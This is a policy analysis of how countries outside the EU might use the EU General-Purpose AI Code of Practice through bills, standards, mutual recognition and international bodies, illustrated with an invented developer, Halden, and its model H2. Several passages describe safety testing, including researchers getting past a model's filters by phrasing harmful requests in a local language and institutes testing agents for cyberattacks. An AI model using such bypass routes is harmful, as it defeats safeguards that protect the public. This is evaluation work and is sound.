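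The Chilean government modelled its AI bill closely on the EU AI Act, according to one of two experts Schwab and colleagues consulted. The bill is one of the most direct cases of legislative borrowing in their survey, but it has not become law. Academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Both experts expected it to go no further in its present form.

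Kenya's bill would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers, and both Kenya's and Nigeria's bills would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes earlier bills from both countries, dating from 2023. Nigeria's called for risk assessment without distinguishing levels of risk, while Kenya's would have introduced licensing for robotics and AI. Critics found the earlier Kenyan bill narrow and hard to enforce.

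Schwab and colleagues write that each of the four current bills would impose duties on evaluation, risk assessment and incident reporting, but their own tables list no incident reporting provision for Chile or Nigeria. Brazil's bill comes closest to covering all three.

### Why rules on uses spread further

Outside Korea, countries that borrowed from the AI Act adopted its high-risk category, which depends on how people use a system. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction that had adopted by name the Act's classification of general-purpose models. Only the EU and Korea impose any duties based on a property of the model itself.

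Timing explains part of this. The European Commission published its high-risk categories in 2021, but EU legislators did not agree on Chapter V, which covers general-purpose AI models, until December 2023. Brazil's bill dates from May 2023, so its drafters could study a complete European scheme for AI used by hospitals and employers, but not one for developers of frontier models.

Domestic institutions also affect adoption. Of the 144 public bodies named in the surveyed documents, about four in five existed before they had any role in AI. A health ministry, for example, already supervises hospitals and can add a rule about diagnostic software, but it has no existing relationship with a San Francisco company that trains language models.

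A law on high-risk uses can require a hospital to supervise its software, but it does little about the most severe risks, such as someone at home asking a chatbot for help with a pathogen. Eleven provisions in the survey deal with assessing whether AI could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Six of them apply before a model's release, of which five are European and one is in Singapore's voluntary AI Verify framework.

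Other countries' rules show hardly any sign of the Code's distinctive methods. Human uplift testing appears in only two of the 101 documents, the Code and an earlier British paper from February 2024.

### Authority over foreign developers

Anton Leicht, the sceptic Schwab and colleagues discuss most, would say these countries are right to leave developers alone. He argues that middle powers never had more than marginal influence over frontier development through their own laws, and that trying to use it has become counterproductive. The United States treats control of its AI industry as a strategic matter, and international agreements cannot force it to do otherwise. Countries without a frontier developer suffer disruption from AI but receive few of the gains. Leicht warns that pursuing sovereignty could leave them on a "permanent periphery". He thinks they should govern how people and companies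 use AI.

The survey gives his argument considerable support, since most of these governments already do what he recommends. The argument is weaker for risks that have no obvious user to regulate, where the developer's safeguards may be the only ones that matter. For example, a central bank can discipline a bank that uses a model carelessly, but no regulator supervises a gang that uses the same model to attack hospitals.

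A country can still have some authority over developers based abroad. The EU regulates American companies through access to its market, and Korea is trying a smaller version of the same approach. *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, in Asia Business Daily, reports that large foreign AI companies, including those two, must name a representative in Korea. Officials then have someone to contact and possibly fine, but they don't get access to the company's test results, and a $20,000 fine won't make a company change its release date.

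Governments can also influence developers through their own suppliers and the companies they regulate. Guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates calls for banks to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. The guidance is not formally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. A developer that wants banks as customers therefore has to satisfy the reviewers, even if it doesn't accept the UAE's authority over AI.

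Leicht distinguishes procurement rules based on the evidence a supplier can produce from rules that favour domestic suppliers, which he considers protectionist. Asking suppliers for evidence from the Code is acceptable under this distinction, so his critique applies mainly to ambitious statutes.

### Staff who can read the reports

Small regulators have few people who can judge a safety case for a frontier model, and higher salaries abroad attract many of those who could. Okolo and Raji list enforcement capacity among critics' concerns about importing EU rules into poorer countries. A statute that copied the whole Safety and Security chapter would give such a regulator hundreds of pages to assess and deadlines measured in days.

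Money and expertise are not enough if an evaluator lacks authority. Eleven jurisdictions in the survey have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office has the power to act on its findings. Britain's skilled testers lack that power. Kenya's bill would give it to a new office, which has no staff yet.

The best reply to the capacity objection is to narrow the task. A financial supervisor needs to know whether criminals can use a model to impersonate bank customers, and perhaps whether the developer has tested this, but not whether the model could help design a virus. Supervisors already have secure channels, legal powers over their banks and some technical staff. They can also share the harder work with institutes in other countries that test models jointly.

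But existing reporting channels can miss AI incidents. A rule on data breaches applies only when there is a breach, so a dangerous model failure that exposes no personal data could go unreported. Asking companies specifically about AI incidents avoids this. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has taken a step in that direction by telling banks and others to report suspicions that arise from generative AI or deepfakes.

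### Investment and access to models

Governments worry that demanding rules will drive away investment or lead developers to withhold their models. In Korea, industry groups openly made the argument about investment. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) criticised broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers" that could constrain innovation. CCIA (2025), an association of technology companies, raised "serious concerns" about the draft decree's rules on transparency, high-impact systems and impact assessments.

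*Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026), a law review article, describes mounting controversy over the Act and how the ministry recalibrated it through detailed rules, apparently in response to the criticism.

Part of the Korean dispute concerned rules on how AI is used, on which the Code offers little. Asking a company for safety documents it has already written is a much smaller burden and seems unlikely to make an investor leave.

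Losing access to products is a more serious concern. Developers have held products back from the EU, and they would lose less by skipping a smaller market. Those delays were mostly over privacy and competition law, so they don't show how a developer would react to a request for a Model Report. But a small country would be unwise to test this alone with a unique set of demands. If several countries ask for the same documents, a developer that refuses puts more of its business at risk, and it can comply with less work per country because it can reuse what it has written.

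Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted stricter AI bills than most countries with larger AI industries. Schwab and colleagues raise the possibility that governments become more cautious about regulating AI once they have an industry to lose. They leave the question open, which is reasonable because the evidence is four bills, none of which has become law.

### Local priorities and rules made elsewhere

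Many governments have more urgent AI problems than severe risks from frontier models. Okolo and Raji report that only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access. Much of the African Union's 2024 AI strategy concerns harms that the Code barely covers, including unemployment, unequal access to AI, pollution from data centres and electronic waste, and the erosion of indigenous knowledge.

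Copying the Code would do little about any of these and would occupy officials who could be working on them. This is a strong argument against a large statute, but a weaker one against asking a developer a few questions, some of which can serve local priorities directly. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in Swahili, so a regulator has good reason to ask which languages the safety testers used.

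Okolo and Raji also object to how rich countries make the rules. They argue that the AI Act and similar frameworks are gaining momentum without the involvement of most of the countries they call the Global Majority, and that imported rules may not suit local norms, economies or institutions. The Code is open to this criticism because the chairs who wrote it worked mostly at institutions in North America and Europe.

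Foreign governments are free to adopt or reject the Code, but this answers only part of the objection. They can choose which questions to ask and set their own limits, which gives them more control than copying the text would. They still have no say over what evidence companies produce, and would gain one only by helping to draft later versions of the Code.

### Using the Code without copying it

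In the ILINA essay, Iradukunda proposes that poorer countries rely on the AI Office's powers. As Schwab and colleagues summarise the idea, a country would keep its own database of serious AI incidents, sorted by the Code's categories of harm, and share it with the AI Office. The Office can demand information from a provider, evaluate a model itself, and order the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Countries could also send alerts to the panel of independent scientists that advises the Office.

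This would work best when an incident abroad reveals a fault that also threatens Europeans. Article 55 concerns risks "at Union level", so the AI Office has less reason to act on a harm that affects only Kenyans. Iradukunda also acknowledges that the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda and that the Office is short of staff.

A country can also request material directly from the developer. Suppose that Lorvia, a fictional country of eight million people, has no AI law and one AI specialist, who works for the energy regulator. The national power company wants to use Halden's model H2 to maintain its software, and the regulator has to approve the contract. Halden has signed the Code, so the specialist asks for material that Halden already has.

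| Request | Where Halden has it | What Lorvia learns |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tiers and promised safeguards | Framework | H2 is in tier 2, which requires filters and stronger security |
| Results of the cyber and safeguard tests | Model Report | H2 completed 16 of 40 simulated intrusions, or 17 with an outside firm's tools; 8 of 200 attempts got past the safeguards |
| Conditions under which the safety argument would fail | Model Report | When to ask for a new assessment |
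| Future first reports on incidents at power companies | Incident reports to the AI Office | Early warning of problems elsewhere |

EU law does not require Halden to answer, but Halden wants the contract and is free to share its own documents. It removes details that could help an attacker, asks for a confidentiality agreement and sends 30 pages within a week. Writing a new report for Lorvia would have taken two months.

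The specialist notices that Halden tested its filters in English, French and German, so rather than repeat the whole assessment, she asks two researchers at the local university to try the same kinds of request in Lorvian. They get past the filters in 22 of 100 attempts, while Halden's own Framework allows at most 10%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from about 15% to 31%.

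The regulator withholds approval until Halden has improved the filters. Halden may also have to update its Model Report, because the result undermines its argument that the safeguards work. In that case the AI Office would learn of a weakness that its own review had missed.

Lorvia's influence depends on the contract. If people there used H2 only through a public app, Halden could ignore the letter. The regulator has to trust most of Halden's figures, but it can make their accuracy a condition of the contract, so that a false answer has consequences even without an AI statute. The request takes Halden little work only while few governments send one. If thirty regulators asked for different extracts in different formats, Halden would soon need a dedicated team to respond, and it might answer only the largest customers.

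## Technical standards and mutual recognition

Halden could answer thirty regulators with much less work if they all wanted the same evidence in the same format, which a technical standard could define. The regulators could also keep their different laws and agree to accept the report Halden had already written for Brussels, an arrangement called mutual recognition.

### From the Code to a European standard

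CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that write European standards, and their members are national standards bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which drafts the harmonised standards for the AI Act.

The Code's safety margin, the buffer between a model's test results and the next risk tier, is a good practice to track as international standards develop. The American state laws have no such rule, so finding it in an international standard would be fairly good evidence of European influence.

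*Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) divides the European standard-setting process into six steps. The table compares these steps with the progress of the AI Act's first standards, which cover high-risk systems such as hiring software.

| Step | Who decides | Progress on the high-risk standards |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission and representatives of EU governments; the standards bodies can refuse | Adopted in May 2023, amended in 2025 |
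| Drafting | Experts in a working group, by consensus | Due in April 2025, missed |
| Enquiry | National standards bodies vote and comment | Announced in October 2025 for the quality management standard |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies accept or reject the text | CEN and CENELEC may skip it for delayed standards |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC | Quality management standard adopted in July 2026 |
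| Citation in the Official Journal | The Commission, after its own assessment | None by February 2026 |

A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it in the Official Journal of the European Union. The European Parliament or a member state can still object to the standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

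CEN-CENELEC adopted a quality management standard for the EU AI Act on 12 July 2026, more than three years after the Commission requested it (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, 2026). Drafting the whole Code took less than a year. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules to allow time for the standards.

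A working group on the safety margin would have to decide how large the margin should be, which the Code leaves to each company. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that its criteria for assessing standards are that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible. The 15-point margin Halden chose for itself would not meet the first criterion.

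The group could replace the chosen margin with a statistical rule, under which a model stays in the lower tier only if the whole 95% confidence range for its score is below the pass mark. H2 completed 16 of 40 simulated intrusions (40%), and its range reaches 57%. That is above the 50% pass mark, so H2 would be in tier 2 whatever margin Halden preferred. If Halden had run 120 intrusions and H2 had again completed 40% of them, the range would end at about 49% and H2 would stay in tier 1. Companies would therefore have a reason to run larger tests. The rule would account only for chance, so the committee would still have to allow for abilities the testers missed.

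Another of the Commission's criteria is that requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. Commitment 8 of the Code, on responsibilities, staffing and risk culture, fits this poorly because it is almost entirely about the company. The criterion can't be absolute, since the Commission itself requested a standard on quality management, but the Code's testing rules would be easier to convert into standards than its governance rules.

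Pouget and colleagues note that a working group sometimes deals with a dispute by leaving out the disputed material. Outside evaluation is one of the Code's more controversial requirements, so it might be dropped during the enquiry.

### Where work on general-purpose models stands

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards says that the standards now in preparation cover only high-risk systems. *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission wanted to test the Code before starting on standards for general-purpose models, and that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030. That date is plausible, because if the Commission requested standards in January 2027 and the work went as fast as it did on quality management, the first standard would appear in about March 2030.

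Other standards bodies may finish standards for frontier AI before European ones do. In June 2026, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to join an American project on frontier AI risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats (*Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports the project.

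Most of the relevant international work takes place in SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are also national bodies. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that Singapore has proposed a standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking generative AI and for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. More than 35 national bodies attended the subcommittee's meeting in April 2026. The proposed standard is probably the closest to the Code's testing rules.

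A separate proposal on evaluating language models, which was at a preliminary stage in January (ISO/IEC, 2026), excludes proprietary models, so it would not apply to most of the models that the Safety and Security chapter covers.

Texts can move between the international and European levels under agreements such as the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN. European standards can refer to an international standard or adopt it in full. For example, ISO/IEC (2025) drafted an amendment that adds generative AI to a terminology standard. The draft also has European and Slovenian numbers, so a definition agreed internationally can reach a national catalogue word for word.

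Adding the Code's safety margin to an international standard would require a sponsor. The Commission is not a national body, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the parent committee of SC 42, lists it as a liaison organisation. The standards body of an EU member state could propose the margin, as Singapore did with its testing methods.

Individual experts may matter as much as formal proposals. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026) introduces a specialist at SaferAI who co-edits the European standard on AI risk management. He also edits the Singapore-backed testing standard and a preliminary ISO/IEC project on the safety of AI models. Although an editor can't impose a text, he can bring a ready-made draft. The Commission supports this kind of work through a programme that has paid over €7 million to more than 900 European experts.

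### Trade rules and the order of publication

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade aims to stop countries from using standards to block imports. Pouget and colleagues link the agreement to European standards bodies' tendency to build on ISO and IEC standards rather than override them.

Whether ISO or Europe publishes a standard first therefore matters for the Code. If ISO adopted a standard on frontier risk that included a safety margin, governments that wanted the same rule could cite an international text, and foreign companies would find it harder to call the rule protectionist. If ISO instead adopted a weak standard before Europe had written its own, the EU would be under pressure to start from ISO's.

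The Commission prefers international standards but asks for a new standard where the international ones don't match the AI Act. It did so for quality management, although ISO and IEC already had a well-known standard on managing AI.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework are not substitutes

The ISO/IEC 42001 standard was published in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should run an AI management system, with policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and regular improvement (Dhiman, 2026, *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*). It contains 38 controls, and accredited bodies can certify a company that applies it. A certificate is typically valid for three years, with an audit each year.

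The AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the American standards agency, is voluntary and offers no certificate. It groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A 2024 supplement on generative AI adds twelve risk areas and more than 200 suggested actions.

ISO/IEC 42001 would require Halden to have a process for assessing risk, and the NIST framework would encourage it to measure the risks it had identified. Neither sets a test for dangerous capabilities, so Halden could follow both without learning whether H2 can break into a power station. Dhiman notes that the ISO standard leaves the meaning of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law.

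Like standards that certify a company's procedures, the Code doesn't set a pass mark, so the two differ less than the Code's supporters sometimes suggest. But a certificate of that kind doesn't satisfy the Code's rules on testing, outside evaluation and reporting.

The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 even for the AI Act's quality management rules, which are much closer to the standard's subject than the Code is. The Commission found that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by risk and in the purpose of their management systems.

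The older documents are still useful as a common vocabulary. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, which draw on decades of practice in other fields. NIST publishes "crosswalks", tables that match parts of its framework to ISO/IEC standards. A similar table for the Code would show companies certified under ISO/IEC 42001 which of their records they could reuse under Commitment 8. It would also show that they have almost nothing to reuse under the testing rules.

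### Speed, consensus and industry influence

Critics who say standards bodies are too slow have plenty of evidence in the high-risk standards. CEN and CENELEC announced in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry went well, the two organisations would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that supporters see this as a fair balance between urgency and openness, while critics, including some of the drafters, think it weakens consensus and could do serious harm.

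Frontier testing would be harder to standardise, because a standard that specified Halden's 40 intrusions in 2027 could be useless by the time it was published in 2030. It makes more sense to standardise things that change slowly, such as the statistical rule, the contents of a test report and the conditions for an independent evaluator. Regulators or testing institutes could then update the tests.

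The complaint about industry's influence is harder to check. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, told the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission answered that the work needs industry's expertise and that companies are the main users of standards. It also cited a committee survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

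That figure offers limited reassurance, because the Commission holds no official statistics and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. "Independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, and the complaint called for consultants to disclose those clients. A headcount is also a poor measure of who has time to draft. CEN and CENELEC don't pay the experts, so a company that can spare an engineer for three years has an advantage over a charity.

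Civil society has some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The EU pays for part of their work. Its grants to the confederation average €366,000 a year and cover standards of every kind, not only AI.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works, because the committee's minutes and membership are not public. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from April 2026, called these significant issues. In November, the Ombudsman published *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The lack of transparency matters particularly to foreign governments, which would be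 adopting a text without being able to see who had argued for what. They might also have to buy it, whereas the Code is free online.

### How mutual recognition would work

One jurisdiction can recognise another's rules or tests without the two agreeing on a common text. The EU already does this in two ways in other fields. Under agreements on conformity assessment, each side accepts product tests by bodies that the other has approved. In a data-protection adequacy decision, the Commission alone decides that another country protects personal data well enough.

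Product testing is the less helpful model for now. Pouget and colleagues give the example of a limit on lead in food, which laboratories can check by testing a sample. A regulator can accept a foreign laboratory's result because the number means the same in both countries. H2's score of 16 out of 40, by contrast, depends on which networks Halden simulated and how good its tools were. An adequacy-style decision looks more practical, because an authority can judge another country's system as a whole even if the two countries use different tests. The drawback is that an authority that grants such a decision unilaterally can also withdraw it without the other country's agreement.

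An arrangement for Model Reports would need five parts.

The two authorities would draw up a table of what each law requires and mark where the requirements overlap. Dhiman warns that such tables can make a voluntary standard and a binding law look interchangeable even though they differ in legal force, in whom they govern and in what they count as risk. Schwab and colleagues point out, for example, that the categories of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents" in California's SB 53 have no direct counterpart in EU law.

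Mutual recognition would require each jurisdiction to trust the outside evaluators the other accredits. The authorities would need to agree on details such as whether an evaluator is still independent if the developer gives it free computing power.

The easiest way to protect confidential material is for the developer to send its own report to the authority outside the EU. The AI Office could then confirm a digital fingerprint of each chapter, so that the other authority knows it has the same text as the AI Office. The most dangerous details could stay in Brussels, where the other authority's staff would have a right to inspect them.

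When a second authority accepts the report, that should mean the company has met its duty to file, not that the authority agrees with the company's conclusion. A regulator in Seoul could accept H2's test results and still find the risk too high.

A recognition arrangement needs terms for withdrawal because laws change. Colorado's first AI law let companies cite ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework in their defence, but Dhiman notes that the state repealed and replaced the law in 2026. A company that had relied on that clause would have lost its benefit. Authorities could limit such losses by giving notice before they withdraw recognition and continuing to accept reports already filed.

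Existing laws leave some room for mutual recognition. The Commission could accept evidence prepared for another regulator as part of the "alternative adequate means" of compliance in Article 55. Companies could cite the Code under SB 53, and Korean officials could name it in their guidelines, but under the American state laws, only federal rules can substitute for the states' own. A digital partnership or trade agreement could give these arrangements a firmer basis, but authorities could start without one.

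### One model in Brussels, California and Korea

Suppose H2 was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and meets Korea's other two tests for high-performance AI. Halden has finished its Framework and Model Report for the AI Office and now turns to the other two jurisdictions.

| Prepared for Brussels | Use in California | Use in Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Largely reusable, but Halden must publish it and cover the ten subjects in the law | A basis for the risk management plan |
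| Results of the cyber and safeguard tests | Halden summarises them in its public report | Evidence for the plan, though Halden has not tested its filters in Korean |
| Conclusion that the risks are acceptable | Halden must judge them again as catastrophic risks | Halden must judge them again under Korean rules |
| Work on manipulation | Not required | Not specifically required |
| Nothing equivalent | Regular summaries of risks from internal use | An account of how Halden protects users |

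Halden can reuse most of its evidence but much less of its reasoning. For example, the gang's attack on hospitals is a central risk in the Model Report but may fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk. Halden therefore can't simply copy its conclusion, but it must also avoid leaving the public with a misleading picture of the risk.

Some invented figures illustrate how much staff time recognition could save. Testing H2 took 60 weeks of staff time and writing the Model Report took 12. Halden needs another 5 weeks for the Californian documents and 7 for the Korean ones, for a total of 84. If both authorities accepted the Model Report with a short annex, each annex might take 2 weeks, reducing the total to 76, a saving of about 10%.

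The saving is small because Halden can already reuse its own tests without anyone's permission. It would be far larger if Korea began to require tests by Korean evaluators. Repeating the work could take Halden another 60 weeks, and an agreement to accept the European results would avoid most of that. Recognition is therefore worth more to companies when several countries have demanding rules than when most require only documents.

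Regulators benefit sooner. California would receive test samples and safety margins that its own law doesn't require companies to disclose, though it would have to want this information and have staff who could understand it.

### Would recognition favour the weakest regime?

If the AI Office accepted Californian documents as equal to a Model Report, a developer would have good reason to write only the Californian ones. It could leave out the work on manipulation, describe its outside evaluators only briefly and state no safety margin. The AI Office would then give up much of what distinguishes the Code, without any change in the law.

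This is a serious objection to full mutual recognition. It is much weaker against California or Korea accepting a European report, because the European report is more detailed than theirs. They would only have to keep their own extra requirements, such as publication in California and the account of user protection in Korea.

One-way recognition may be hard to negotiate, since the other side will want something in return. The EU could offer to accept particular pieces of evidence instead of whole reports. A test by a Californian evaluator could count towards the Code's requirement for outside evaluation if the evaluator had enough time and skill, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. An Illinois audit could count as evidence that a company follows its Framework.

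Accepting tests one by one would save companies less work, but it would let the AI Office refuse a poor test without ending the whole arrangement. The Office would also need to keep asking for material that no other regulator requires. Otherwise, companies could argue at each renewal that the EU doesn't need anything California doesn't require.

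## Promotion through international bodies

Mutual recognition works between two authorities at a time, while an international body could reach dozens of governments at once. It could do this with a test or report form that they can all use, or with a treaty that obliges them to act. Several bodies already do some of this for AI.

| Body | What governments or companies put in | What comes out | Whom it binds |
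|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima Process, with reporting run by the OECD | Companies answer a questionnaire about how they manage risk | Public reports in a common format | No one |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government institutes supply testers and test questions | Joint test results and advice on methods | No one |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Governments sign and ratify | Duties under international law | States that ratify, once it is in force |
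| United Nations dialogue on AI governance | Governments and other participants send delegates | A summary of the discussion | No one |
| United Nations scientific panel on AI | Forty experts review the evidence | An annual report and shorter briefs | No one |

The founding texts of these bodies don't mention the Code. Nearly all of them predate it, and the UN resolution that created the dialogue and the panel came only a few weeks after it.

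### A public questionnaire for developers

In the Hiroshima code of conduct, published in October 2023, the G7 asked developers of advanced AI to take eleven actions, such as testing models before release, securing them against theft and publishing their capabilities and limits. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting framework for the code, in which companies fill in a seven-part questionnaire and the OECD publishes their answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Japanese companies such as NEC and Fujitsu. Chatham House noted in August 2025 that a growing number of companies were reporting.

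A signatory of the Code should find the questionnaire easy, since the Code's drafters built on the Hiroshima text and the questionnaire is much less demanding than the Code. Halden could write that it runs simulated intrusions and consults outside experts where appropriate. It wouldn't have to disclose that H2 completed 16 of 40 intrusions, or that its safety margin is 15 percentage points, and the OECD wouldn't check the answer. According to Prović, the Code and the voluntary frameworks agree on what developers should do, and the main difference is that the Code specifies what to test, when to test it and how to document the result.

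Adding a few precise questions to the form would narrow the gap: how large the company's safety margin is, how many days outside evaluators had, and whether they could use the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Companies could answer each in a line or two. A regulator in a country like Lorvia could then compare developers before deciding what to request from them. The G7 governments would probably have to agree to the change, and the United States rejects international rules on AI.

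### Joint tests by government institutes

The network of testing institutes grew out of the 2024 summit in Seoul. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), governments said they might work together through "the exchange or joint creation of evaluations, data sets and associated criteria". Ten members launched the network in San Francisco that November: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. The AI Office, which supervises the Code, represents the EU in the network and so helps to design the tests.

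The institutes' first joint exercise, in late 2024, was a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Testers in several countries examined its general knowledge, multilingual ability and tendency to make things up when summarising text. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

In the second exercise, the institutes translated harmful requests into ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi, and gave them to one Mistral model and one Google model. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. Automated graders sometimes disagreed with human graders about whether an answer was safe, so an institute that relied on automated grading alone could have reported the wrong result.

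The third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents. One group of institutes tested whether agents leaked sensitive information or assisted fraud, and another tested how well agents could carry out cyberattacks. The institutes said they were mainly studying how to run such tests, so the scores are weak evidence of how dangerous the models were.

Halden's invented figures show why method matters so much. Suppose two institutes run the same 40 simulated intrusions on H2. The first gives the model one attempt at each network, and it succeeds in 40% of them. The second allows three attempts and counts any success. If H2 had a 40% chance at every attempt and the attempts were independent, it would break into

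1 − 0.6³ = 78%

of the networks. The real figure would be lower, because some networks would defeat H2 however often it tried, but it could easily exceed Halden's 50% pass mark. Without the safety margin, H2 would then be a tier 1 model at the first institute and a tier 2 model at the second.

The network is the best existing body for spreading the Code's testing rules. Appendix 3 of the Code already specifies how much time and access testers should have, and AI Office staff could propose the same terms for the network's next testing exercise. An institute in Singapore or Nairobi could adopt them without accepting the rest of the Code. The network is less useful for spreading the other commitments, since institutes that test models have no reason to agree on risk committees or incident deadlines.

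### The treaty and the United Nations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, report that the EU and 18 countries, including Britain, Canada and Japan, had signed it. None had ratified it by March 2026, so it was not yet binding. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

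Even in force, the Council of Europe's AI convention would be an indirect route for spreading the Code. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it avoids technical detail about AI. Parties must have measures for assessing and reducing risks, but they have considerable freedom in how they apply these to private companies. The EU could cite the Code as one of its measures, and another party could copy it, though the convention wouldn't require that. The convention's concerns also match only part of the Code's Safety and Security chapter. They cover harmful manipulation of voters much better than the risk of AI helping someone make a pathogen.

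The UN General Assembly created its AI dialogue and scientific panel in August 2025, and scheduled the dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, so the panel can't tell governments to adopt the Code. But it could assess whether practices such as safety margins or outside evaluation work. In countries that distrust European rules, a favourable finding would probably carry more weight than anything the Commission could say.

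El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report from September 2026, says that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the panel's first thematic brief and invited outside experts to contribute, including staff at frontier developers and safety institutes. The AI Office has evidence that the panel would find useful, but most of it is in confidential Model Reports. The office could share findings that don't identify a company, such as how often outside evaluators got higher scores than the developer's own testers.

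The UN can reach many countries, but only with weaker commitments. Golpayegani and colleagues point out that 193 countries adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which governments apply voluntarily and which imposes no duties on companies.

### The Code at the India summit

Supporters of the Code presented it to an international audience at the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the safety chapter's chairs, gave a speech. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, then made the political case for the Code. Digital Watch's *How the EU's GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026) includes a transcript of the discussion.

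Benifei said legislators had left the details to a code so the rules could be clear and still adapt to new technology. He hoped the Code would become a "reference point" for wider international discussion. The moderator went further and called the safety chapters "probably standards to which other countries can sign up to".

That offer is unclear, because only providers can sign the Code, not governments. A government could endorse the Safety and Security chapter, include it in its guidelines or ask suppliers to follow it, but the moderator didn't specify which, or name a country that wanted to do so. Benifei's account was also imprecise. He called the drafting a "co-legislative process", although neither the Parliament nor the Council voted on the text, and he linked the Code to cyberbullying, which isn't one of its four specified risks.

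Each speaker on the panel raised a difficulty, though none attacked the Code. Benifei warned that the AI Office needed the means to match very powerful companies, and said many companies already did much of what the Code sets out.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who studies AI risk, noted that the heads of leading companies say they would like to take more safety measures but can't because of competitive pressure, both commercial and geopolitical. He wanted countries to create conditions in which companies could share expertise or even slow down, with Chinese developers taking part as equals. A code that binds companies in one market achieves only part of this. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names him as chair of the scientific panel that advises the AI Office, so he can now raise this concern from within the European system.

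Paula Goldman, an executive at the software company Salesforce, recommended starting with how people use AI. In her view, organisations adopt AI slowly because they don't know when to trust it, and when they should trust it differs between medicine and customer service. Most countries without frontier developers already take this use-based approach in their laws.

### A call for a global institution

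On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly's high-level week, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal for international control of frontier AI. The full text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission:

- **EU members:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland (its president and its prime minister), Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain;
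- **other countries:** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates;
- **the European Commission:** its president, Ursula von der Leyen.

The head of the institution that published the Code signed the text, but it mentions neither the Code nor the AI Act. Much of its content is similar to the Code's. The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to consider an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The Code has no provision for convening states, since its tiers trigger only safeguards inside a company.

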